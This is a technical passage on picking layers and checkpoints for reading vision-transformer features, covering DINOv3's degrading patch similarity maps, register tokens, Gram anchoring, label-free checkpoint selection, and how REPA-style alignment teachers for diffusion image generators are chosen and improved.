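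Now compare this with a second layer, where the classes differ more but the noise is greater.

| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages on the first number | −0.5 and +0.5 | −5 and +5 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Variance of each of the other numbers | 25 | 1 |
| Accuracy of a probe on all three numbers | 99.99997% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy of a probe on the two plotted coordinates | 50% | 97.7% |

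The first layer has the higher probe accuracy, but its plot doesn't separate the classes, so someone who looks only at the plots will wrongly conclude that this layer has lost the class. t-SNE and UMAP may not help, because they start from the distances between points, and in the first layer these barely depend on class. The average squared distance is 100.02 between two points of the same class and 101.02 between points of different classes.

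One check, based on the last row of the table, is to fit a second probe to only the two plotted coordinates and compare its accuracy on held-out points with that of the full probe. A large gap means the plot leaves out most of the separation. The share of variance the plot retains can't replace this check, as the 99.5% in the example shows.

To show the separation, one can plot the full probe's direction on the horizontal axis and the largest principal component of what remains after removing that direction on the vertical axis. One should also explain the choice of axes and plot only held-out points, since a probe may separate even random labels on its training points.

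Scaling can also distort a comparison between layers. In the large DINOv3 model, a few dimensions have extremely large values that are similar for all patches and images and grow with depth. Removing them after training hardly affects performance, so they seem to carry little information. But a large value common to all patches pushes every cosine similarity towards 1, which can make a similarity map look nearly uniform. The network's final normalisation step shrinks these dimensions at the last layer, but applying it to earlier layers reduced performance on some tasks. *DINOv3* recommends rescaling earlier layers with PCA or with batch normalisation, which standardises each dimension.

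Tasks scored on parts of an image, such as segmentation or tracking, are closer to what a map of patch features should show, so they are a better guide to choosing a layer for the map than accuracy at classifying whole images. But different tasks favour different maps. When Meta's researchers tuned Perception Encoder only to match SAM's outlines, its maps became locally clear, but similar objects, such as two cats in one picture, got dissimilar features. Tracking improved and every other task got worse. A crisp map can therefore show that patches within an object belong together without showing that the model groups objects by kind. Maps can also get worse during training while classification improves, as happened with DINOv3.

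### A procedure for choosing

1. Decide what will use the activations. Test the layers with the target task's own labels and the same kind of decoder as the final system. For a nearest-neighbour search, compare layers by nearest-neighbour search. If the network's weights will also change, try a few layers with that training included, as Meta's researchers did with layers 41, 47 and 50.

2. Choose the layer on the validation set and report its score on the test set. When splitting the data, keep all patches of an image and all frames of a video in the same set. Chen and colleagues set aside 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images to choose settings, then retrained on all of them before using the test set. Without a separate test, the winner's score is too high. If 24 layers were equally good and each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, the best would look about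 1.9 points better than it is.

3. Treat all layers alike. Rescale each one using the training set only, and give every probe the same range of settings to try. Include the last layer as the baseline.

4. Put error bars on the differences between layers, not just on each layer's score. Suppose two layers are tested on 1,000 images and score 90% and 91%. If only the first is right on 20 images and only the second on 30, the difference is 1 point with a standard error of about 0.7, too little to prefer either layer. For tasks scored patch by patch, resample whole images to get the error, because patches in the same image are not independent.

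5. Treat layers that the data cannot separate as tied, and settle the tie on practical grounds. An earlier layer saves computation because the layers after it can be dropped. The last layer is easier for others to reproduce. Combining layers is also an option: in the largest ImageGPT model, features from five layers reached 72.0% on ImageNet, against 68.7% for the best single layer, though with five times as many inputs to the probe.

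6. If there are no labels for the target task, use labels from a similar one, such as another geometric task for depth. Skean and colleagues found that several measures that need no labels, including how sharply the activations turn from one word to the next, closely followed task scores across the layers of a Pythia model. But such a measure ranks the layers in one fixed order, so it cannot be right for two tasks with different best layers.

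7. Before publishing a plot, run the two-coordinate check on the chosen layer and its neighbours. Use the result only to choose a layer for reading or plotting, since the best layer for steering may be a different one.

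## DINOv3: accuracy rose while the feature maps got worse

Meta's researchers tracked the training of their largest DINOv3 model with two linear probes. One classified whole images, and its accuracy rose throughout training. The other labelled the parts of an image, and its score began to fall about a fifth of the way through. The similarity maps also got worse, and the classification probe revealed neither decline.

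### Two linear probes on one model

DINOv3 learns from images by self-supervised training, which needs no labels. Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, and the teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. *DINOv3* takes ten crops from each image, two large and eight small. Given one crop, the student learns to match the teacher's output for another crop of the same image.

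A vision transformer processes the patches along with one extra vector, the CLS token (short for "class"), which belongs to no particular place and whose output describes the whole image. The matching loss, called DINO, compares CLS tokens. Another loss, iBOT, trains the student to predict the teacher's output at patches hidden from the student. At the training size of 256 × 256 pixels, with patches 16 pixels wide, the network produces one CLS token and 256 patch vectors.

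For classification, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to the CLS token on ImageNet. For segmentation, they fitted a linear layer to the patch features on Pascal VOC, a dataset of photographs with outlined objects. They scored segmentation by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the prediction and the truth overlap divided by the area that either covers, calculated for each class and averaged over classes.

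ImageNet accuracy kept improving throughout the million training iterations. Segmentation performance declined after about 200,000 iterations and ended below its early level. Segmentation also declined in a model with about a billion parameters. At 200,000 iterations, the maps of each patch's similarity to a chosen patch were smooth and confined to the right region. By 600,000, many unrelated patches had become similar to the chosen one.

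Both scores came from linear probes, so linear probing itself did not hide the problem. The CLS probe's accuracy doesn't directly measure the patch vectors, because the probe doesn't read them. The choice of probe mattered even more because the researchers planned to train for as long as results on other tasks improved, with a constant learning rate and no set end point, and the ImageNet score gave them no reason to stop.

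### Drift towards the CLS token

The researchers also found that the cosine similarity between the CLS token and the patches rose during training. They concluded that the patch features were becoming less local as the whole-image loss increasingly dominated the patch loss.

A simple model shows what such a drift would do. Suppose each patch feature is a·g + l, where g is a unit vector common to the whole image and l is a unit vector, perpendicular to g, that depends on the object. Patches on the same object share the same l, and different objects have perpendicular ones. Two patches on different objects then have a cosine similarity of

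a² / (1 + a²)

The similarity between patches on different objects is 0.2 when a is 0.5, and 0.8 when a is 2. The similarity between patches on the same object stays at 1, so the similarity map loses most of its contrast as a grows. But a linear probe can use weights perpendicular to g, in which case its accuracy does not depend on a.

This kind of drift would therefore make the feature maps worse without lowering the segmentation score. In DINOv3 the maps and the score both got worse, so the patches must also have lost local detail, or mixed it with whole-image information in a way that a linear layer could not undo. The measured drift is consistent with the decline but does not fully explain it. Removing the CLS token's direction from every patch and refitting the segmentation probe would help separate the effect of drift from these other changes.

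### An earlier fault: register tokens

DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, had bad maps for a different reason. Its attention maps, like those of other vision transformers, had bright spots, often in empty background. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced the spots to a few patches whose output vectors were about ten times as long as the rest. In DINOv2, these patches made up 2.37% of the total. They became distinct around layer 15 of 40, appeared only after a third of training, and occurred only in the three largest of six model sizes.

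To find out what these patches contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single patch vectors, either long or ordinary.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | Long patch |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the image (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The patch's own pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
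| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The long patches held less information about their own location and more about the whole image. They tended to look much like their neighbours, so the network lost little by discarding their contents. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large networks learn to reuse such patches to store information about the whole image.

The probes alone could not confirm this, so the researchers changed the network by adding a few extra vectors, called registers, to the input and discarding them at the output. The long patches disappeared in networks trained this way. A probe on a register identified aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% for long patches in the matching network without registers. Ordinary patches hardly changed. The whole-image information had moved from the patches to the register, as the storage explanation predicts.

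The next table gives scores without and with registers. Object discovery means locating an object without training on labels. The method used here is LOST, which compares patches directly.

| Model | ImageNet probe | Segmentation probe (ADE20k) | Object discovery (VOC 2007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3 → 55.4 |
| DeiT-III (trained with labels) | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
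| OpenCLIP (trained with captions) | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 38.8 → 37.1 |

For DINOv2 and DeiT-III, cleaner maps made a large difference to object discovery but little difference to either probe's results. This is partly because so few patches were faulty that a segmentation probe that got all of them wrong would mislabel only about 2% of the image. LOST finds objects by expanding a region from a starting patch to similar patches, so a few misleading patches can do much more harm.

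OpenCLIP is an exception, because object discovery got slightly worse even though registers removed its long patches too. For OpenCLIP, LOST used the attention "values" instead of the output features, and these values were already free of artefacts before registers were added. So how much a bad map matters depends on which vectors the application uses.

Retraining may not be necessary. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the high-norm patches to particular neurons and edits their activations to imitate registers in an already trained network.

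DINOv3 has four registers, and the lengths of its patch vectors stayed stable throughout training, so its noisy feature maps were a new problem. This time, a segmentation probe revealed it.

### Gram anchoring

Meta's researchers repaired the patch features by training the model to reproduce the patch similarities of an earlier checkpoint. Let X_S be a matrix with one row for each of the student's P patches and d columns, one per dimension, with every row scaled to length 1. Let X_G be the same matrix for the earlier checkpoint, the Gram teacher. The added loss is

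L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

The product X Xᵀ is the Gram matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the cosine similarity between patches i and j, so row i, arranged in the shape of the image, is the similarity map for patch i. The loss sums the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two matrices.

This fixes the similarities but not the features. If Q is any rotation or reflection of the d-dimensional space, then QQᵀ is the identity matrix, and

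(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = X QQᵀ Xᵀ = X Xᵀ

Rotating all of the student's patch features for an image together does not change the Gram loss. A simpler loss, ‖X_S − X_G‖², would pull every feature back toward its old value and could undo what the model had learned since. *Consistent View Alignment Improves Foundation Models for 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) calls the simpler approach first-order alignment and the Gram version second-order.

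Because the Gram loss compares patches only within one image, this freedom allows each image to have its own rotation Q. "Dog" patches in two photographs could then point in unrelated directions, and a linear probe, which uses the same weights for every image, could fail even if the similarity maps were perfect. The researchers kept the other losses on, and these have to keep features consistent across images.

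The DINOv3 team started Gram anchoring only after a million iterations, to save computation. Performance on segmentation and other patch-level tasks improved markedly within the next 10,000 iterations, so the damage was reversible. Every 10,000 iterations, they replaced the Gram teacher with the current, repaired teacher. They also gave the Gram teacher images at double resolution and shrank its feature maps to the student's size, which made the target similarities smoother.

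| Gram teacher's checkpoint | Teacher's image size | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Gram anchoring | – | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| 200,000 iterations | Normal | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| 200,000 iterations | Double | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| 100,000 iterations | Double | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

The segmentation score rose by 5.4 points while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.2. Choosing between these models by ImageNet accuracy would have meant picking the one with the worst patch features.

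Gram teachers taken from 100,000 and 200,000 iterations gave similar results, but one from a million iterations was harmful. Its patch similarities had already degraded, so training the model to match them preserved the fault. The smaller DINOv3 models learned from the finished large model, which stayed fixed. Their patch features did not degrade, so they did not need the extra loss.

### What anchoring preserves

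A Gram teacher can pass on only the similarities it has. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, tested what this means for different kinds of local information. They trained models of four sizes on ImageNet, with and without the iBOT loss, and made two measurements that need no labels:

- To measure appearance, they used linear probes to predict each patch's colours, edges and texture.
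- To measure matching, they cut a piece out of an image and checked whether its patches were most similar to patches from the right part of the full image.

Adding iBOT improved segmentation at every model size. In the two smaller models, it lowered matching accuracy by 11.8 and 16.9 percentage points, while appearance remained about as easy to decode. In the two larger models, matching accuracy rose by 3.3 and 4.0 points, but appearance became harder to decode from the last layer. Segmentation scores can miss such losses because the labels are coarse. If a whole building is labeled "building", features can stop distinguishing its windows without lowering the score.

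Weng and colleagues then added Gram anchoring for the last 40 of 300 epochs (passes through the data), using one of two initial teachers. The standard teacher was an earlier checkpoint of the same model, and the other was trained without iBOT. In ViT-B, the second-smallest model, matching accuracy rose from 24.8% to 30.1% with the standard teacher and to 40.8% with the teacher trained without iBOT. The video tracking score rose from 55.5 to 57.6 and 61.4, respectively. In the larger ViT-L, the standard teacher improved segmentation but made tracking worse. The teacher trained without iBOT improved tracking and made appearance easier to decode, but lowered matching accuracy.

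These models are far smaller than DINOv3's largest, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over. But the results show that better segmentation after Gram anchoring does not prove that all local information has recovered.

Results from other fields are also mixed. In *HERO*, Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on microscope images of tumour tissue for 450,000 steps, then for 20,000 more with a Gram loss that anchored it to its checkpoint from step 200,000. Its average score on a set of classification and segmentation tasks rose only from 0.776 to 0.780. An index of robustness to differences between hospitals rose from 0.881 to 0.892, but the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity fell from 0.414 to 0.404. The comparison has no model that trained for the same 20,000 steps without the Gram loss, so some of these small changes may come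 from the extra training.

In the 3D medical study, matching Gram matrices across two views of a scan consistently helped the network ResEnc-L but not the transformer Primus-M. The researchers suspected that transformers benefit less in medical imaging. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) reports the opposite for photographs. Researchers took four classifiers trained with labels and trained them further to match DINOv3's Gram matrices. All four got better at judging which patches belong to the same object, and the two transformers improved more than the two convolutional networks. How much the loss helps probably depends on the teacher and the task at least as much as on the architecture.

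### How common the decline is

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, looked for the same pattern in sixteen self-supervised methods. They measured segmentation on four datasets throughout training, and in every method the last checkpoint did worse than the best one. Overfitting to the training images doesn't seem to be the cause, because segmentation still fell by 4.0 points from its peak when they trained and tested the original DINO method on the same dataset, COCO.

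The decline is widespread, but serious in only some methods. For eight of the sixteen methods, the checkpoints that Dai and colleagues selected without labels beat the final ones by half a point or less on the COCO-Stuff dataset. Some gap will appear by chance, as it does when one picks the best of many layers. The gain was 15.8 points for MoCo v3 and 4.1 for the original DINO.

The causes also seem to differ. MoCo v3's patch features collapsed into fewer dimensions, while DINO's stayed spread out but formed groups that became harder to separate.

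Several of the same researchers later proposed an explanation for the poor feature maps in DINOv2-style training in *CODI* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In the last layer, the CLS token takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the patches, with weights that add up to 1. The gradient that each patch receives from the whole-image loss through this average is proportional to the patch's weight. A patch with 0.1% of the attention therefore receives a hundredth of the gradient that reaches a patch with 10%. The CLS token concentrated on a few distinctive details, such as an animal's eyes or mouth, and segmentation errors were most common in patches with little attention.

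In their remedy, the student's target for each hidden patch is 90% the teacher's output for that patch and 10% CLS output, instead of the patch output alone. They compared this with Gram anchoring in a small model, ViT-S, trained on ImageNet.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy (nearest neighbours) | VOC segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, final checkpoint | 76.9 | 68.3 |
| DINOv2, best checkpoint for segmentation | 75.9 | 69.4 |
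| DINOv2, then Gram anchoring | 76.7 | 70.2 |
| DINOv2, then CODI | 76.8 | 71.4 |
| CODI from the start | 77.1 | 73.1 |

Adding CLS information to the patches helped here, even though the problem described in *DINOv3* was that patches became too similar to the CLS token. The 10% mixture made patches of different classes more similar, but it did so even more for patches of the same class, which made the classes easier to separate. A mixture with 50% CLS output, however, lowered segmentation to 60.5. A rise in overall similarity is therefore not always harmful, as the simple model with a·g + l also suggests.

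Part of the gain comes from the new targets being less sharply peaked, not from whole-image information. In a shorter run, softening the patch targets by the same amount without any CLS output gave 1.5 of the 3.8 points gained. CODI's advantage over Gram anchoring was measured on a model roughly 300 times smaller than DINOv3's largest, using a test of segmentation by category. It doesn't show which method produces better similarity maps.

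### Choosing a checkpoint for clean maps

Where retraining is not an option, one can choose an earlier checkpoint. If labels are available, a segmentation probe on each saved checkpoint is the obvious test. Dai and colleagues' 2025 paper offers an estimate for use without labels, the Dense representation Structure Estimator:

DSE = M_inter − M_intra + λ · M_dim

To calculate it, they ran 2,048 training images through each checkpoint and sorted the patch features into clusters, which stand in for the unknown classes. M_inter is the average distance from a patch to the nearest centre of another cluster. M_intra is the typical radius of a cluster. They used a radius because the clustering method assigns every patch to its nearest centre, so if they had compared distances patch by patch, every patch would have counted as correctly placed, however poor the features.

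M_dim is the effective number of dimensions that the features occupy. With p_i as the share of the i-th singular value (a measure of spread along one direction) in the total, it is

M_dim = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

Four equal shares give a value of 4, and a single dominant share gives a value close to 1. The factor λ puts M_dim on the same scale as the difference between the distances. Dai and colleagues then looked for checkpoints whose DSE was at least as high as at the two checkpoints before it and the two after it, and kept up to three of these with the highest DSE.

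Averaged over methods and datasets, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between DSE and segmentation was 0.57, so DSE put roughly four in five pairs of checkpoints in the right order. The checkpoints it selected beat the final ones by 3.0 points on average. Selecting with labels gained 3.6 points but took about a hundred times as much compute. MoCo v3 accounts for much of DSE's gain, which averages 2.0 points without it. For DINO, the correlation was between 0.00 and 0.15 on three of the four datasets. The chosen DINO checkpoints still beat the last one on those three, but such a low correlation gives little reason to trust DSE on DINO's descendants.

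DSE also estimates how well classes separate, which is not quite what a similarity map shows. A more direct test is to fix a set of images and reference patches before training and compare their maps at every checkpoint. *A Seismic Foundation Model for Dense Feature Extraction* (2026) describes choosing a checkpoint in a similar way. The model's patch similarities became fragmented while the training loss was still falling, so the researchers used an earlier checkpoint as the Gram teacher. That checkpoint had already learned the structure of seismic images and still had coherent maps. Weng and colleagues' matching test can quantify the comparison, since it uses the same cosine similarities and needs no labels.

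The drawback of using an early checkpoint as the final model is that the rest of the model has had less training. In the ViT-S comparison, the best checkpoint for segmentation gained 1.1 points on segmentation and lost 1.0 on ImageNet. Gram anchoring gained 1.9 points on segmentation and lost only 0.2 on ImageNet. If further training is possible, an early checkpoint is therefore more useful as a Gram teacher than as the final model.

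## Representation alignment: probe accuracy as a guide to training image generators

Patch features can also serve as a training target for another network, and researchers now often use them this way to train image generators. REPA, the method that made this popular, began from a probe curve.

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. Training mixes an image x with random noise ε, in proportions set by a number t between 0 and 1:

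x_t = (1 − t)x + tε

The network receives x_t and t and learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the image to the noise. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and moves against the predicted direction in small steps. A diffusion transformer is a transformer trained for this task. Like a vision transformer, it cuts its input into patches, and it usually works on a compressed version of the image. SiT, the model used in most of the experiments below, comes in three sizes: SiT-B/2 (12 layers), SiT-L/2 (24 layers) and SiT-XL/2 (28 layers).

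The usual score for such models is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). Researchers run real and generated images through Inception v3, the classifier that Alain and Bengio probed, and compare the two sets of feature vectors:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean vectors of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. Unless noted, the FIDs below are for sampling without guidance. Guidance strengthens the influence of the class label and usually lowers FID a lot.

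### The probe curve behind REPA

Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, probed a SiT-XL/2 trained for 7 million steps. They averaged each layer's activations over all patches and trained a linear probe to predict the ImageNet class. Accuracy peaked at layer 20, well below that of DINOv2's features, and then fell quickly. They concluded that diffusion transformers are slow to learn good features from denoising alone, and that the last layers discard some of what was learned to produce fine detail.

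Their remedy, REPA (short for representation alignment), adds a second term to the denoising loss:

L = L_denoise − λ · (1/N) Σ_n cos(y_n, P(h_n))

In this formula, y_n is the feature that a frozen teacher such as DINOv2 computes for patch n of the clean image, and h_n is the diffusion transformer's activation vector for the same patch of the noisy image. The projector P is a small three-layer network that converts h_n to the teacher's number of dimensions. N is the number of patches, and λ was 0.5. P resembles a probe, except that its gradients also change the diffusion transformer. Neither P nor the teacher is needed to generate images.

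Yu and colleagues attached this loss at layer 8 of SiT-XL/2. The model reached an FID of 7.9 after 400,000 steps, while the same model without the loss reached 8.3 after 7 million, a reported speed-up of more than 17.5 times. The improvement in final quality was smaller. With guidance, the best FID fell from 2.06 to 1.80, or to 1.42 when the guidance was refined further.

### Accuracy and FID in REPA's own results

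The probe curve peaked at layer 20, but the loss worked best at a much earlier layer. Yu and colleagues trained SiT-L/2 models for 400,000 steps each, with DINOv2-L as the teacher and the loss attached to a different layer in each model. They then probed that layer in each model.

| Aligned layer | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy (%) | 66.2 | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 |
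| FID | 10.3 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 12.1 |

From layer 8 on, accuracy rose while FID got worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that early alignment leaves more layers for modeling fine detail. Part of the rise in accuracy may be due to depth alone, because each probe read a different layer.

They also compared teachers, always applying the loss at layer 8. The probe accuracy is again measured on the diffusion transformer's own layer, not on the teacher's.

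| Teacher | Probe accuracy (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.8 |
| MAE-L | 57.3 | 12.5 |
| DINO-B | 59.3 | 11.9 |
| MoCo v3-L | 63.0 | 11.9 |
| I-JEPA-H | 62.1 | 11.6 |
| CLIP-L | 67.2 | 11.0 |
| SigLIP-L | 68.8 | 10.2 |
| DINOv2-L | 68.1 | 10.0 |
| DINOv2-g | 65.7 | 9.8 |
| DINOv2-B | 65.7 | 9.7 |

Across the nine teachers, accuracy and FID mostly improve together, with a correlation of −0.84. Across the six depths, the correlation is +0.87, so FID tends to get worse as accuracy rises. Someone choosing by accuracy would have picked SigLIP-L, which is close to the best teacher, but also layer 16, which is the worst of the six layers.

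Yu and colleagues concluded that teachers with better probe results lead to better generators. Their results from nine teachers support this, but three of the teachers are versions of DINOv2, and none combined strong classification with poor patch features.

### Twenty-seven teachers

In *What Matters for Representation Alignment*, Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 27 image encoders, including newer models. They measured the accuracy of a linear probe on each encoder's own patch features, then trained a SiT-XL/2 with REPA for 100,000 steps, using that encoder as the teacher. The correlation between accuracy and FID was only −0.26. With 27 points, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about one time in five. Without two outliers, higher accuracy went with slightly worse FID.

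Singh and colleagues found a better predictor in the similarities between patches. Their default score, local versus distant similarity (LDS), is

LDS = average of cos(x_i, x_j) over near pairs − average of cos(x_i, x_j) over distant pairs

where x_i is the teacher's feature for patch i. The distance between two patches is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from one to the other. A pair is near if this is less than half the height of the patch grid, and distant otherwise. On a 16 × 16 grid the limit is eight steps. A high LDS means that similarity maps tend to be bright around the chosen patch and dark far away. The score needs no labels.

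The absolute correlation with FID was 0.85 for LDS and between 0.85 and 0.89 for three related scores. Each score therefore accounts for more than 70% of the variation in FID among the teachers, compared with 7% for accuracy. The result also held for smaller SiT models and for another measure of image quality, CMMD.

Perception Encoder's core model and two of its spatially tuned versions show the difference clearly.

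| Teacher | Accuracy (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| PE-Core-G | 82.8 | 32.3 |
| PE-Spatial-G | 72.4 | 22.0 |
| PE-Spatial-B | 53.1 | about 21 |

PE-Spatial-B is also more than twenty times smaller than PE-Core-G, so comparing these two alone shows little about patch similarities. PE-Spatial-G is a fairer comparison because it is the same size as PE-Core-G. Its LDS is about 0.4, against 0.1 for PE-Core-G. SAM2-S, the small encoder of a model that outlines objects, reached only about 24% accuracy but gave an FID of 25.3, also better than PE-Core-G. But low accuracy is not itself an advantage, since DINOv2-B had about 72% accuracy and an even better FID of 19.

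It is less clear that the *spatial* arrangement of the features is what matters. Features that encoded nothing but each patch's position could get a high LDS. One of the related scores avoids this problem by using object outlines, and asks whether patches on the same object are more similar than patches on and off it. But the score with the highest correlation, 0.89, ignores position altogether. It measures how far the patch features, scaled to length 1, lie from their average, and works out as

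RMSC = √(1 − s)

where s is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of patches in an image, counting each patch's pairing with itself. Shuffling the patches would not change it. So the correlations may largely reflect how much the patches of an image differ, whatever their arrangement.

### Mixing the CLS token into the patches

The 27 teachers differ in size, architecture, training data and training method. Any of these could affect both the patch similarities and the FID. Singh and colleagues therefore took a single teacher, DINOv2, and changed only its output. They added a multiple of the whole-image CLS token, c, to every patch feature p_i:

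p_i′ = p_i + αc

As α increased from 0 to 0.5, the accuracy of a linear probe on the patch features rose steadily from 70.7% to 78.5%, but the FID of the generators trained with these features worsened from 19.2 to 25.4.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the teacher's features while keeping the encoder and training recipe the same. The change in α must therefore have caused the change in FID, apart from random variation between runs. If higher accuracy were enough to make features a better target, FID should have fallen. The correlation of −0.26 shows only that accuracy is a poor guide to choosing among many different encoders.

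The mixing did not remove any local detail from the teacher. Write p̄ for the average patch feature of an image. After mixing, the average is p̄ + αc, and each patch's difference from it is

(p_i + αc) − (p̄ + αc) = p_i − p̄

This is the same as before. What changed is how much these differences count in REPA's loss, which depends on the angle between vectors.

The simple model of DINOv3's similarity maps, in which each patch feature is a whole-image part a·g plus an object's own vector l, shows the effect. Suppose that c equals g and that a is 0.5. Setting α to 0.5 then raises a to 1, and the similarity between patches on different objects rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Now consider a generator that has learned only g and predicts it for every patch. Its cosine similarity with the teacher is

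a / √(1 + a²)

which rises from 0.45 to 0.71. Learning the local vectors as well could have added up to 0.55 before the mixing, but only 0.29 after it. The loss thus rewards the generator more for knowing what the image shows overall, and less for knowing how its parts differ.

The experiment is limited because adding the CLS token both raises accuracy and lowers the contrast between patches. It shows that higher accuracy does not guarantee a better teacher, but it does not show that whole-image information is itself harmful.

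Ji, Quiroga-Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *Supply the Global, Supervise the Local*, separated the two. Let ŷ_n and ĥ_n be the teacher's feature and the projected activation for patch n, both scaled to length 1, and let ȳ and h̄ be their averages over the image. The similarity in REPA's loss then splits into two parts:

(1/N) Σ_n ŷ_n·ĥ_n = ȳ·h̄ + (1/N) Σ_n (ŷ_n − ȳ)·(ĥ_n − h̄)

There are no other terms because the differences from an average add up to zero. The first part compares the images as a whole, and the second compares how their patches differ. Ji and colleagues trained SiT-B/2 models for 50,000 steps with each part alone, using three random seeds. Aligning only the whole-image part improved FID by 9.7 points, and aligning only the differences improved it by 20.1. The differences alone even did better than the full REPA loss, with an FID of 73.9 against 77.7. (FIDs are high this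 early in training.)

Whole-image information therefore helped, but only about half as much. Together with the CLS experiment, this is good evidence that REPA works mainly by teaching the generator how the parts of an image differ.

### iREPA

If a large common component makes a teacher worse, removing some of it should make the teacher better. Singh and colleagues tested this with iREPA, which makes two changes to REPA in fewer than four lines of code. The first is to normalise the teacher's features within each image:

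y_i = (x_i − γx̄) / σ

Here x̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of each dimension over the image's patches, and γ was between 0.6 and 0.8. With γ = 1, this step would exactly undo the mixing-in of the CLS token, because adding the same vector to every patch shifts x̄ by that vector and does not change σ.

The other change replaces the three-layer projector with a single 3 × 3 convolution, which combines each patch with its eight neighbours. Singh and colleagues had found that the original projector lost some of the contrast between patches. *PixelU* (2026), which describes a generator that works directly on pixels, also found that a convolutional projector worked better than the original kind.

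The table shows FIDs for SiT-XL/2. WebSSL-1B is a large encoder trained without labels or captions.

| Teacher | REPA | Convolution only | Normalisation only | Both (iREPA) | REPA, 400,000 steps | iREPA, 400,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | 19.1 | 18.5 | 17.7 | 17.0 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| DINOv3-B | 21.5 | 17.8 | 18.3 | 16.3 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| WebSSL-1B | 26.1 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 16.7 | 9.4 | 7.5 |
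| PE-Core-G | 32.3 | 25.0 | 21.7 | 18.2 | 10.4 | 7.8 |

(The first four columns of scores are for 100,000 steps.)

Each change helped with every teacher, and PE-Core-G gained the most. The gap between the best and worst of these teachers at 100,000 steps shrank from 13 points to 2. PE-Core-G's features must have contained much of the local detail that the generator needed, but the original loss transferred it poorly. A ranking of teachers therefore holds only for the loss used to test them.

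The gains also shrink with longer training, so with a good teacher, iREPA mostly makes early training faster. For DINOv2-B, the improvement fell from 2.1 points at 100,000 steps to 0.2 at 400,000. *Beyond Point-Wise Matching* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 6.67 for iREPA at a million steps, slightly worse than the 6.4 published for REPA.

### What a generator needs from its teacher

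Xu and colleagues also tried matching the patch similarities directly, with a loss much like DINOv3's Gram anchoring. They trained SiT-B/2 for 400,000 steps. Without any alignment, the FID was 33.0, and REPA lowered it to 24.4. Matching only the similarities gave 25.6 or 24.3, depending on how they measured the mismatch. They describe this as a failure to improve on REPA, but it shows that matching the similarities alone can provide almost all of REPA's gain. Using both losses lowered the FID to 21.4, so matching the features still helps.

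Probe accuracy can be the better guide when the encoder is used for something other than alignment. In a representation autoencoder, the encoder's features replace the compressed image, so the diffusion model generates features and a decoder turns them into pixels. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored 27 encoders both as alignment teachers and as encoders in representation autoencoders. The table gives the absolute value of the correlation with FID.

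| Role of the encoder | Probe accuracy | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher for REPA | 0.34 (higher accuracy, worse FID) | 0.89 |
| Source of the features to generate | 0.81 | 0.13 |

When the same encoder served in both roles, neither measure alone predicted FID well, but their average had a correlation of 0.83 with FID.

Whole-image information can also help as an input. Ji and colleagues gave the generator one extra vector, the average of the teacher's patch features for the image. After 400,000 steps, SiT-B/2 had an FID of 24.4 with REPA alone, 16.5 with the extra vector alone and 9.3 with both. During generation there is no image to compute the vector from, so a separate small model has to supply it. This makes the generated images slightly less varied.

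A whole-image target can also help. *Representation by Design in Generation* (2026) added a class-token loss to a text-to-image model that already had a patch loss, and FID fell from 2.517 to 2.369. The added loss also improved probe results on the patches, so learning whole-image features doesn't have to make local features worse.

REPA's probe curve correctly showed that the diffusion transformer's features were weaker than DINOv2's, and all nine teachers in the first comparison lowered FID by at least a third. But Yu and colleagues averaged the activations over all patches before probing, which cancels the differences between patches. The curve therefore could not show which teacher would best supply the missing local detail.

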